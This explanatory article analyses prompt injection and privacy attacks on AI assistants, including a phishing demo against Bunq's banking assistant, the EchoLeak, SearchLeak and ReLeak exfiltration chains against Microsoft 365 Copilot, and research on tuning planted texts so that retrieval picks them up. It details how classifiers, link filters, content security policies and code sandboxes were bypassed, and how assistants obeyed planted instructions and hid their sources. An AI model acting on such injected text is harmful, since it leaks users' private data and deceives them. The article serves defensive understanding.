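# Prompt injection and privacy attacks on AI web search, document retrieval and plugins

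## How search, retrieval and plugins put outside text before a model

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft 365 Copilot is software built around a language model, a system that takes in text and continues it. The model's context is everything it is given when it produces an answer: the developer's instructions, the user's question, and any material the assistant has fetched. Early chatbots fetched nothing, but current assistants search the web, look things up in company files and mailboxes, and call third-party software. Each of these features adds text that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

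Giving a model outside text through search, retrieval or plugins creates two security problems. The first is prompt injection. In the form that matters most for these features, a stranger plants instructions in a web page, an email or a database field, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. The second is that private material can leak to someone who has planted nothing, such as a person who asks the system well-chosen questions or watches its network traffic.

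### A bank transfer of two cents

Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an assistant in its app that answers questions about the customer's account. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, a case study from the security company Blue41, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how they made the assistant act against its user at a cost of €0.02.

The attacker sends a bank customer two cents, writes instructions in the transfer's description field, and does nothing else. Later, the customer opens the bank's app and asks the assistant to show recent transactions. The assistant's software fetches the records, including the attacker's transfer, and places them in the model's context next to the question. The model follows the instructions in the description, and its reply shows the customer what looks like the bank's own request to log in again. This is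 phishing, the theft of credentials by posing as someone the victim trusts. It is unusually well disguised because the message appears inside the bank's app and can cite the customer's real payments.

Bunq already had filters against malicious text. They flagged a cruder version of this description with high confidence but missed this one because, read on its own, it looked much like ordinary transaction data. The bank then changed the assistant and confirmed with Blue41 that the changes worked. This was a controlled demonstration, and Blue41 sells monitoring for AI assistants, so it has an interest in showing that filters are not enough. But a second security company later got into another bank's assistant the same way, as described below.

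### From the question to the context

With web search, the outside text comes from the open internet. In an example from OpenAI, a biotech researcher asks ChatGPT for the latest on drugs that target CCR8, a protein of interest in cancer treatment. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT typically rewrites such a question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to outside search providers. The results come back as text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar process in its documentation for developers. The model determines from the prompt when to search, and Anthropic's servers run the search and return the results to the model. This can happen several times before the model writes its final answer. By then, the context contains the developer's instructions, the user's question and material from several websites.

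Anyone who can publish a web page could have written that material. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) noted in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can raise a prepared page in the rankings with ordinary search engine optimisation, or post on social media. In Microsoft's Edge browser, the chatbot Bing Chat could summarise the page a user had open in a sidebar beside it, and instructions on the page affected the model even when human visitors could not see them.

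A company that wants answers from its own files usually relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages from a document store and adds them to the model's context for it to use in its answer. Beforehand, software splits the files, emails or records into short passages and computes an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, so passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

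Now an employee asks how much leave new parents get. In a step called top-K retrieval, the system computes an embedding for the question too, compares it with the stored ones, and picks the K closest passages, where K is a number the developer chooses, such as five. A passage about "time off after the birth of a child" will rank high even though it shares almost no words with the question. The system copies the five passages into the context, and the model writes its answer.

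That ranking does not depend on who wrote a passage, so a paragraph from a stranger's email competes on the same terms as the staff handbook. A company's document store contains text written by employees, job applicants, suppliers and customers with complaints. If the store covers mailboxes, anyone who knows an address can add text to it. EchoLeak, an attack that got company data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, came in by email. Some systems skip embeddings and fetch records with an ordinary database lookup, but this also puts strangers' text in the context.

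A plugin is third-party software that an assistant can call. In current products, plugins are called connectors, or MCP servers after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for attaching them. For example, a programmer might connect an assistant to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and ask it to go through the open issues, which are bug reports and requests that people have filed. Before the programmer asks, the context already contains a description of what each of the plugin's tools does and what inputs it needs. The model produces a structured request to list the issues, and the assistant's software runs it and adds the text of the issues to the context. The model may then call another tool. An assistant that chooses and carries out several such steps to finish a task is an agent.

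Anyone with an account can file an issue on a public project, so strangers may have written much of the issue text that a plugin returns. Tool descriptions are also outside text, written by whoever made the plugin. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious MCP servers that hide instructions in their tool descriptions and that an agent cannot distinguish from honest servers.

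### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from material

Older software had a similar flaw, and programmers found a proper fix for it. In SQL injection, a website visitor types database commands into a box meant for, say, a username. A careless program pastes that text into its own database query, and the database runs all of it. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends its command and the visitor's text separately, and the database never interprets the text as a command.

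Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of the attack. Willison, a software developer, hoped for a similar fix, with one slot for the instructions and another for the data. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

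In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, explains that a language model does not handle data and instructions separately. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far. In the Bunq case, the bank's rules, the customer's question and the stranger's payment description formed one sequence. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

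Developers try to mark the difference by putting special labels around each stretch of text to show its role (developer, user, tool result and so on) and training models to treat tool results as information, never as orders. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how those labels affect the model internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label itself. They then relabelled real user messages as tool results and applied the probe. If labels determined how the models represented roles, the score for "user" should have dropped to about zero. It stayed between 76% and 88% across four models, so how the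 text sounded affected the representation more than its label did.

This affects what agents do. Ye and his co-authors tried 1,000 times to get an agent to send out a secret file with a planted command, varying the wording around the command. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) ranged from 2% when the command registered least as user text to 70% when it registered most.

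Not every planted command works. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, on OpenAI models from 2025, standard injections succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one, where the figure was 26%. Success rose to 56–70% when the planted text also imitated the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues think the models had memorised familiar attacks without learning to recognise where a text came from. They took internal measurements only on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well those results apply to the largest systems. Still, the pattern fits the Bunq case, where the crude attempt failed and the careful one succeeded.

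### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The examples of 2022 were direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the person typing and the developer suffers most of the damage. The developer writes a fixed instruction, such as to translate whatever follows into French, and the user enters text that contradicts it. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and people soon got it to repeat its own instructions and threaten the president.

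In indirect prompt injection, the attacker does not interact with the assistant directly. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term in February 2023, when chatbots had just begun to search the web, and compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. The two-cent transfer is another case, in which the customer asked a routine question and did nothing careless.

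Jailbreaking, by contrast, targets the model's own safety training. A user who talks a model into giving a drug recipe it would normally refuse has jailbroken it. In March 2024 Willison (2024) complained that people kept using one term for the other. His test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is that an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application joins trusted and untrusted text. One attack can involve both, but the distinction matters for defence. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still fail the bank's customer, because asking someone to log in again doesn't look dangerous.

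### What data theft requires

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Sending the data to a place the attacker controls is called exfiltration. An app can do this just by loading an image from a web address that contains the stolen text, and a link that the user clicks can work the same way. The GitHub plugin that Willison discusses met all three conditions on its own, because it could read private projects, read issues filed by strangers, and publish proposed code changes.

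The bank's assistant can be taken apart in the same way, assuming that its replies may contain links.

If the software leaves payment descriptions out of the context, a stranger's words in them do not reach the model and cannot start an attack. Blue41 recommends leaving out any field that the question doesn't require as a default. Without the descriptions, however, a customer who asks what a payment was for gets no useful answer, and other fields, such as merchant details, can also carry outside text.

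Without the private data, the planted instructions still reach the model, and it may still produce the false login request. But there is no account information to steal or to make the request convincing. The assistant also cannot list anyone's transactions, which was its purpose.

If planted text has no way to send data out, it can still distort the reply, but the account data stays on the customer's screen. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) illustrates this with an attack on the assistant of a second bank, the company's own, which it does not name. The attack placed instructions in the payment references of two one-cent transfers. The app displayed the model's reply as live web content, so code assembled from the references could run in the customer's banking session and send account information to an outside server. In the recorded demonstration, the testers also repeated some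 of the instructions in the customer's question, so the attack did not rely on the transfers alone. Two days after the report, the bank had changed how the app displayed replies so that such code no longer ran, a fix that did not depend on the model ignoring the references.

The three conditions describe theft by the assistant, but Blue41 demonstrated phishing at Bunq, in which the customer hands over the secret. An assistant with no links and no outside connection could still display a false warning with a telephone number to call. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, acknowledges that his conditions cover only exfiltration, and welcomes a rule from Meta that adds the power to change things, such as making a payment or deleting a file. That addition still does not cover an assistant that only reads records and misinforms its user.

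### Leaks without a planted instruction

In the second family of attacks, the attacker learns private information from the system's normal behaviour. The attacker may be someone with ordinary access to the assistant, such as an employee or a paying customer, or an outside observer. These attacks involve no planted text, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions does not help.

One target is the stored documents. A system that answers from passages will sometimes repeat them, so a user may be able to copy part of a private collection by asking many questions. Attackers often need much less than the text. Membership inference, for example, determines only whether a given record is in the collection, but if the collection holds an addiction clinic's patient files, finding someone's record there reveals that they were a patient.

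Attackers can also target the embeddings. An embedding must preserve much of a passage's meaning for retrieval to work, and embedding inversion uses this to reconstruct some or all of the text. A company might guard embeddings less closely than the files they came from because they look like meaningless numbers.

The user's questions can also reveal private information. A biotech researcher's questions about CCR8 could tell a competitor where the company is heading, and web search sends a version of the question to another firm. OpenAI states that it may send business and education customers' search queries to Microsoft's Bing, without account or device identifiers or IP addresses. This hides who asked, but the query itself could still name an unannounced project. Someone who can only watch the encrypted connection between user and assistant can't read the words, but can see the size and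 timing of the data, which depend in part on what the user asked and what the model replied.

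## Emails that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other business programs. To answer an employee's questions, it draws on any company material that employee has permission to read, including their mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Since January 2025, outside researchers have repeatedly found ways to make it leak this material to strangers. They described which safeguards they got past, so Copilot is a good case for studying how a large company's defences hold up over time.

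The first of these attacks was EchoLeak (vulnerability CVE-2025-32711). The attacker needed only an employee's email address.

### How EchoLeak worked

Aim Labs, the research team at the security startup Aim Security, found the flaw. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* how an outsider can get text into a company's Copilot. Only employees can use Copilot directly, but an outsider can email one of them, and Copilot can then find the message when it searches that employee's mailbox.

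Aim's team wrote one long email with sections presented as guides to common office topics, such as onboarding or leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve part of it for many different questions. When an employee asked about parental leave, Copilot's context could include text from a stranger's email alongside the company's real policy.

Security researchers call such an attack zero-click because the victim only has to use the product normally. The employee does not open the email, follow a link or approve a request, but does have to ask Copilot something. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, wrote that Copilot scans emails in the background, which suggests that the email alone was enough. In Ravia's account, however, Copilot fetches the email only when a question calls for it.

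Microsoft had expected these attacks, which it calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA). Its first safeguard was a set of classifiers, models trained to recognise planted instructions and stop them before they reach the language model. Aim got past them by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the email's recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot. Ordinary business email is full of requests to collect, check and send things, so a classifier that blocked every such request would block much legitimate email. Ravia adds that developers have few realistic examples of planted instructions to train a classifier on.

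The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. Web servers log the addresses requested from them, so any request for that address would deliver the information to the attacker. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an outsider directs the model to data that only the employee may see.

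The second safeguard removed links to outside websites from Copilot's replies before the employee could click on them. Copilot writes its replies in Markdown, a simple notation that the app converts into headings, links and pictures. In Markdown, the address usually comes directly after the link's text, but a writer can also put a short label there and give the address elsewhere. Microsoft's filter caught the usual form but missed the labelled one, which the app also turned into a working link. The filter and the display software followed different rules about what counts as a link, an ordinary programming mistake that gave Aim a complete attack, provided that the employee clicked.

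Using an image instead of a link removed the need for the user to click, because a browser requests an image as soon as a reply contains one. Markdown's syntax for images is nearly the same as for links, and the filter had the same gap for both.

A third safeguard, the content security policy, blocked the attack at this point. This is a list that a website sends to the browser, naming the domains from which a page may load images and other material. Copilot's list consisted mostly of Microsoft's own services, so the browser would not load an image from Aim's server. Aim's researchers then searched the list for a permitted service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A service in Teams had no such condition. The browser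 requested the image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server then requested the attacker's address with the stolen text in it. The policy did not block this second request because it controls only what the browser requests.

Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, so a reference to a strange email might have alerted someone. The email therefore included a request that its "recipient" never mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, note that the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

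Accounts differ on how much data the attack could expose. Goldman describes Copilot searching internal files on the attacker's behalf. Ravia makes the narrower claim that an attacker could get anything in the model's context, which included the chat so far, the documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's name and organisation. By Ravia's account, the data exposed depended on what the employee was working on, so a question about parental leave would expose much less than one about a planned acquisition.

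None of these safeguards checked whether private text was leaving the company in a URL that an outsider had supplied. The classifier checked wording, the filter looked for one way of writing links, and the browser compared a domain with a list. Aim could defeat each safeguard separately by changing a detail that the theft didn't depend on.

### Five months to a fix

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that the company's researchers spent about three months taking Copilot apart to learn how it worked. They found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft's security response centre. Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found related problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Microsoft published its advisory and Aim published the research.

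Gruss told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side" for such a repair. He said it took that long partly because the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft said it had dealt with the problem before any customers were affected and was adding "defense-in-depth measures", which it did not name in its statement.

Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application. Reddy and Gujral add that people had largely considered prompt injection theoretical until then. Willison (2025), writing on the day of the disclosure, called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which planted instructions put private data into the address of a link. Willison is right about the pattern, and those earlier cases make "theoretical" hard to justify. But unlike the attacks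 he describes, EchoLeak did not need the victim to click. It also got through several safeguards at a company that had prepared for this kind of attack.

Reddy and Gujral propose several defences based on Aim's published account, but did not test them. One is to keep outside email apart from internal documents in the context and label it as carrying no authority. Experiments by Ye and colleagues showed that labels alone are a weak barrier. Reddy and Gujral also suggest access rules based on where a text came from, and a stricter content security policy, which work even when the model follows injected instructions. They report that Microsoft's patches apparently included options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations, which makes its answers less complete.

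### One click on a Microsoft address

In 2026 the data security company Varonis published three Copilot flaws that instead required the victim to click a link to a real Microsoft address.

The first, Reprompt, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Like many AI services, Copilot let a link contain a question, which ran as soon as someone opened the link. An attacker could therefore send a link containing a question of their choice. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* describes how the attacker could then continue the exchange, using each of Copilot's answers to prepare the next instruction, and extract data a little at a time. Researchers at two other companies, Tenable and LayerX, had already written about the same feature in ChatGPT and in the AI search engine Perplexity.

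Varonis was surprised to find that the method also worked in the business product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, the part that searches a company's emails, meetings and files. The victim clicks the link, and Copilot carries out the instructions in it. In the demonstration, the instructions were to find an email and put its title in the address of an image. Email titles can be sensitive because services often put one-time login codes in them.

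Microsoft also had a safeguard against dangerous output. It wrapped Copilot's reply in a code block, which makes a browser show the reply as plain text and ignore any image in it. But Copilot displays a reply as it is being written, and Microsoft added the code block only once the reply was complete. By then the browser had requested the image, sending the data in the image's address.

The content security policy was again the last obstacle, and a Microsoft service again provided the way around it. When a user searches Bing by image, Bing's servers fetch the picture from any address the user supplies, and Bing was on Copilot's list of permitted domains. It had also been on the list that Ravia printed in his EchoLeak article a year earlier. Whatever Microsoft had done about the Teams service since then, Copilot still permitted another service that could pass on requests. Varonis recommends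 that companies review such lists and treat every domain that fetches addresses for its users as a possible route for leaking data.

In SearchLeak, the attacker's text reached the model as the user's own question, whereas in EchoLeak it came with the retrieved material. Training a model to distrust retrieved text would therefore not have helped against SearchLeak. The attacker could also choose what to search for, instead of waiting to see what an employee's question brought up. But the victim had to click a link, and might have noticed Copilot working on a question they had not typed. Phishing filters were unlikely to block the link because it pointed to Microsoft.

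Microsoft classed SearchLeak as critical, though its scores on CVSS, the standard ten-point scale for the severity of vulnerabilities, were more moderate. Microsoft gave it 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). According to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in early June, before Varonis published.

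The third flaw, CoSnitch, took much longer to fix. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch*, the flaw was reported to Microsoft in December 2025 and patched on 18 August 2026, about eight months later. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak faster, even though the whole category of flaw was new to it then. Here too, one click on a genuine-looking link was enough. Varonis argues that the flaw could have moved large amounts of data without setting off the alarms that security teams rely on. The company sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in that claim, but the slow patch is bad even without it.

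### ReLeak and its three ways out

By then the team behind EchoLeak was studying Copilot again. Cato Networks, a network security company, had bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs had become Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the lab published Simonovich (2026), *ReLeak*, which describes three new zero-click attacks on Copilot.

All three attacks begin the same way as EchoLeak. An employee receives an email with hidden instructions and leaves it unread. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against cross-prompt injection blocked none of the three. The attacks differ in how they send the data out.

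In one of them, Copilot put confidential information into an image's address, the browser loaded the image, and Microsoft's Bing servers passed the request to the attacker. This closely resembles the last part of SearchLeak, but the victim no longer had to click on anything. Cato reported its findings from 29 July onwards, at least seven weeks after Microsoft had patched SearchLeak, so the June patch must have left some route through Bing open, perhaps because Microsoft had repaired a different part of the chain.

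Another attack used Copilot's ability to create documents. The planted instructions made Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the stolen data in its address. Microsoft's systems then requested that address while processing the stored file in the background. Antipov (2026) gives the most detailed account, in Russian, in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"). He reports that in Cato's tests the data went out one to eight minutes after the conversation with Copilot ended, even if the employee never opened the file. A filter on Copilot's replies or a browser policy cannot stop this, because the request comes from a server and the chat may already be closed.

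The last flaw did not need a relay. Copilot's code interpreter runs small Python programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet, in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment. Antipov notes that Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic goes in or out. Cato's researchers broke that isolation and had the code send data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 8.6, raised from an initial 7.4.

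The sandbox failure is in one respect the most worrying of the three. Blocking network access should in principle work even when the model has been completely misled, because it doesn't depend on recognising bad text. But someone has to build it correctly, and a company that relies on the documentation can't easily check whether they did. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) draws the same lesson for software developers.

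Other researchers besides Cato have escaped Copilot sandboxes. In August, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) showed that a malicious document could give an attacker a live connection to the victim's chat session. Unlike EchoLeak's email, which had to contain all its instructions in advance, ChatMate let the attacker read Copilot's answer and then decide what to ask next. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a similar attack on another Microsoft product, in which a malicious add-on fetched commands from the attacker's server and sent back emails, files and chat history.

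The code interpreter is also available to the custom agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, but nobody has confirmed that the ReLeak flaws affected those agents.

### Has Copilot become safer?

Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The dates, which for ReLeak come from Faisal, allow a rough check of that claim.

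| Flaw | CVE number | What the victim has to do | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | Ask Copilot a question | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | CVE-2026-42824 | Click a link | – | Early June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | – | Click a link | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak: code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | Ask Copilot a question | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 |
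| ReLeak: generated file | CVE-2026-124132 | Ask Copilot a question | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak: image through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | Ask Copilot a question | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 |

Microsoft's repairs have some strengths. It made them on its own servers, so they reached every customer without IT departments having to install an update. It finished each one before the researchers published. It fixed the high-severity sandbox flaw within four to seven weeks of the report. The two other ReLeak flaws took about three to three and a half months, which is still faster than EchoLeak. But CoSnitch, which came between EchoLeak and ReLeak, took eight months, so repair times did not improve steadily.

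Cato has the better case on how the attacks get in. In January 2025, an outsider could email an employee instructions that Copilot would later follow, and this was still possible in the summer of 2026. Microsoft's classifiers missed the planted text both times. Gruss had told Goldman in 2025 that the basic flaw was the use of trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and that a lasting solution would need a new design or additional controls around the model. The published fixes mainly addressed the ways data could get out, but Microsoft kept adding useful features, such as generating files and running code, that attackers could also use to send data out.

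The number of flaws is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers find more when more of them are searching, and searching has become easier. Antipov reports that Cato's staff directed AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. A product could become harder to attack while the list of published attacks grew longer. Success rates would help show whether that has happened, but Ravia gives none for EchoLeak and Varonis gives none for SearchLeak. Both show that an attack could work, but not how often an email like Aim's would have succeeded against an ordinary company or whether that rate has fallen since.

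Nobody has reported a real theft by any of the EchoLeak or ReLeak methods. For EchoLeak, this assurance comes from Microsoft, which is in the best position to look for traces because its own servers passed on the requests. For ReLeak, it comes from Cato, which says it knows of no affected customers but cannot search Microsoft's records. Victims would also find these attacks hard to notice, because the email stays unread, the answer need not mention it, and in most of the variants the final request to the attacker comes from a Microsoft server rather than the employee's computer. The lack of reported victims is therefore reassuring about large-scale abuse, but much less so about a careful attacker who sent a few emails to one company.

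## Getting a planted document retrieved

In EchoLeak and ReLeak, Copilot first had to pick the attacker's email out of the rest of the mailbox, which is why EchoLeak's email covered so many topics. Many laboratory tests of prompt injection skip this step by having the user ask about the "latest email", which holds the planted text, or by searching a collection that contains only the planted text.

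In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a 2026 paper for the USENIX Security conference, Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether a search for an ordinary question would return a planted document when thousands or millions of genuine documents compete with it.

### The ranking condition

Most retrieval systems compare embeddings by cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers u and v, the formula is:

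sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top part multiplies the lists position by position and adds up the results. The bottom part multiplies their lengths, so that only the direction of each list affects the score. The score is always between −1 and 1. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which contain many more numbers.

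If the system fetches five passages (K = 5), a planted passage reaches the model only when fewer than five genuine passages score higher. Suppose an employee asks how to claim travel expenses, and the best genuine passages score 0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.74 (made-up numbers). The planted passage has to beat 0.74. An instruction to send files to an outside address is unrelated to expenses and might score 0.10, so it would not reach the model. If the attacker adds wording that raises the score to 0.78, the passage ranks fourth and replaces the one that scored 0.74. At a company that has written more about expenses, the fifth-best passage might score 0.80, and the same attack would fail.

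An outside attacker usually can't see the genuine passages, so they don't know what score to beat and can only push the planted passage's score as high as possible.

### Ten tokens that win the ranking

Chang and colleagues used 11 standard collections for testing search systems, each containing between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted a text telling the model to answer "Yes" whatever the user had asked. On its own, this text never ranked in the top five results in any collection. An older trick, copying the expected question in front of the instruction, worked better, but its success varied between collections. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, it succeeded only about 20% of the time.

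Their own method splits the planted text into two fragments. One carries the instruction, and the other, about ten tokens long, only raises the similarity score. A program finds the short fragment by generating random strings of tokens, attaching each one to the instruction, and embedding the result. It keeps the strings that bring the text closest to the target question, then generates a new batch that favours the tokens in those strings, repeating this for several rounds. This is a version of the cross-entropy method, a decades-old optimisation technique.

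The attacker only needs to send text to the embedding model and receive embeddings, a service several companies sell, and does not need to know how the model works inside. Finding a text fragment that gets the document retrieved is manageable because many embedding models pool contributions from all the tokens in a passage, so word order matters little. The resulting fragment is a jumble of words, many of them ordinary words from the topic.

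With ten tokens, the planted text reached the top five for 94% of questions on average, compared with 63% for five tokens and 28% for three. The size of the collection made no clear difference. The attack succeeded almost every time among the 5.4 million documents of FEVER, a fact-checking collection, but only 77.5% of the time among the 87,000 of ArguAna. Success depended on the score of the fifth-best genuine passage, which the planted text had to beat. In MS MARCO, the largest collection, that score averaged about 0.75 where the attack succeeded and was around 0.82 where it failed. A company is therefore most vulnerable on subjects it has written little about.

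Chang and colleagues tested 11 collections with one small embedding model, and eight embedding models on one collection of financial questions. The near-100% retrieval that the paper's summary reports across 11 collections and eight models therefore doesn't cover every combination of the two. On the financial questions, the attack succeeded every time with seven models and 90% of the time with the eighth, OpenAI's. Larger and newer models were no safer. Preparing a fragment for one question cost $0.21 with OpenAI's embedding service and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's.

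### From one email to a stolen key

After the planted text is retrieved, the attack still depends on the model following it. To test the whole attack, Chang and colleagues built an assistant over the mailbox of an employee of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails are now a public research collection. They had a language model write ten questions the employee might ask, such as how to correct errors in deal records, and planted one email for each question. Each email claimed that the assistant could not read the messages until it ran a script. The script sent out the user's SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers.

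When GPT-4o ran a team of agents, the theft succeeded in 80% of attempts, with a spread of seven points between repetitions. That figure comes from the paper's results table; the abstract says "over 80%". A single GPT-4o agent ran the script in only 2–4% of attempts. Chang and colleagues suggest the team is more vulnerable because the agent that runs code gets the request from an agent it trusts and never sees the original email.

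The single agent was not safe in general, though. With the new method, it obeyed a planted email telling it to send a survey link to all the user's contacts in up to 98% of attempts. Sending email is part of an email assistant's normal work, so it looks less dangerous than running a strange script.

The 80% is also only partly due to the new search method, because it comes from a version that combined the optimised fragment with a copy of the question. In this test, a copy of the question alone got the email retrieved every time, and the theft then succeeded in 56% of attempts. The optimised fragment made more difference in another task, which tested whether the email could spread itself. There, the agent rewrote the user's question before searching, and a copied question got the email retrieved only 56% of the time, against 100% for the fragment.

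GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current models. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested somewhat newer models by placing documents with dangerous technical advice in their context. GPT-5.3 repeated the advice in 46.7% of cases and Llama 4 in 93.3%. This is little evidence about key theft, because the study used only 15 cases per model and measured whether the models repeated bad advice, not whether they acted on it. But the results suggest that newer models still rely too readily on retrieved text.

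### False facts are easier to plant than instructions

Early research on planting text in document stores mostly used false facts. The best-known example is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), the attacker writes each planted passage for one question and has it assert a chosen answer. For the attack to work, the system must retrieve the passage and the model must then repeat its claim. In the simplest version, the attacker gets the passage retrieved by putting the question itself in front of the false claim.

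*PoisonedRAG* reported 97% success with five planted documents per question, counting any reply that contained the false answer as a success. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) repeated the attack with one document per question and had GPT-4 judge whether the reply endorsed the false answer. Success fell to 48.2%. Much of the difference comes from these stricter rules, so the original figure is a poor guide to what a single planted document can do.

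A false fact has an advantage in the ranking because it is already about the question. Chang and colleagues also planted false passages without tuning them, and with an older embedding model these reached the top five for 46% to 100% of questions, depending on the collection. Their untuned instructions had never reached the top five.

A planted false fact can only spoil the answers that draw on it, while a planted instruction can make an agent send email or run code. The two also need different defences, because a filter that looks for commands will miss a passage that just gives the wrong capital of France.

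### What the attacker has to know

The attacker must guess what someone will ask, but the exact wording matters little. Chang and colleagues tested a proposed defence in which a program rephrases each question before the search. In most collections, retrieval of the planted fragment fell by less than ten percentage points, though there were exceptions, including a collection of COVID-19 research where it fell to about 44%. When they prepared the fragment for several phrasings at once, retrieval recovered, and on MS MARCO it was higher (79%) than it had been without the defence (70%).

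An attacker therefore needs to guess the subject. Employees at every large company ask about expenses and parental leave, but it is much harder to guess what one executive will ask about a secret merger. The tests also used a separate planted text for each question. A thousand texts at $0.21 each would cost $210, but a thousand odd emails might attract attention.

The attacker also needs access to the embedding model the target uses, or a similar one. Fragments prepared on one of Alibaba's Qwen models usually worked on the others, but fragments prepared on any other company's model succeeded against OpenAI's at most 30% of the time. Using OpenAI's model still gives a company only limited protection, since anyone can buy access to it and prepare the fragment on it.

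Keeping the choice of model secret may not work either. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) presents a way to identify a closed system's embedding model by sending the system specially prepared questions and checking which subject the results are about. For 14 of 19 candidate models, enough questions worked for the correct model to pass the test, regardless of how the top 100 passages were then reordered. An outsider who can only send email cannot query a company's assistant, but could run such a test on their own subscription to the same product.

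### Keyword search and reranking

Chang and colleagues tested only systems that rank by embeddings. Many products also search by keyword, usually with a formula called BM25, which scores passages higher when they share words with the question, especially rare words. A hybrid system adds the two scores. A string of tokens chosen for its effect on an embedding may contain few of the question's words and so get a low keyword score.

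Thornton measured this with 50 attacks on a collection of about 68,000 posts from a computer security forum. An attack succeeded only if both of its planted documents reached the top five results. With embeddings alone, 38% of attacks succeeded, and none did once Thornton added keyword search. When Thornton prepared the documents for both kinds of search, 20–44% succeeded, but this test used a sample of only 2,000 documents, which may have made the attacks easier.

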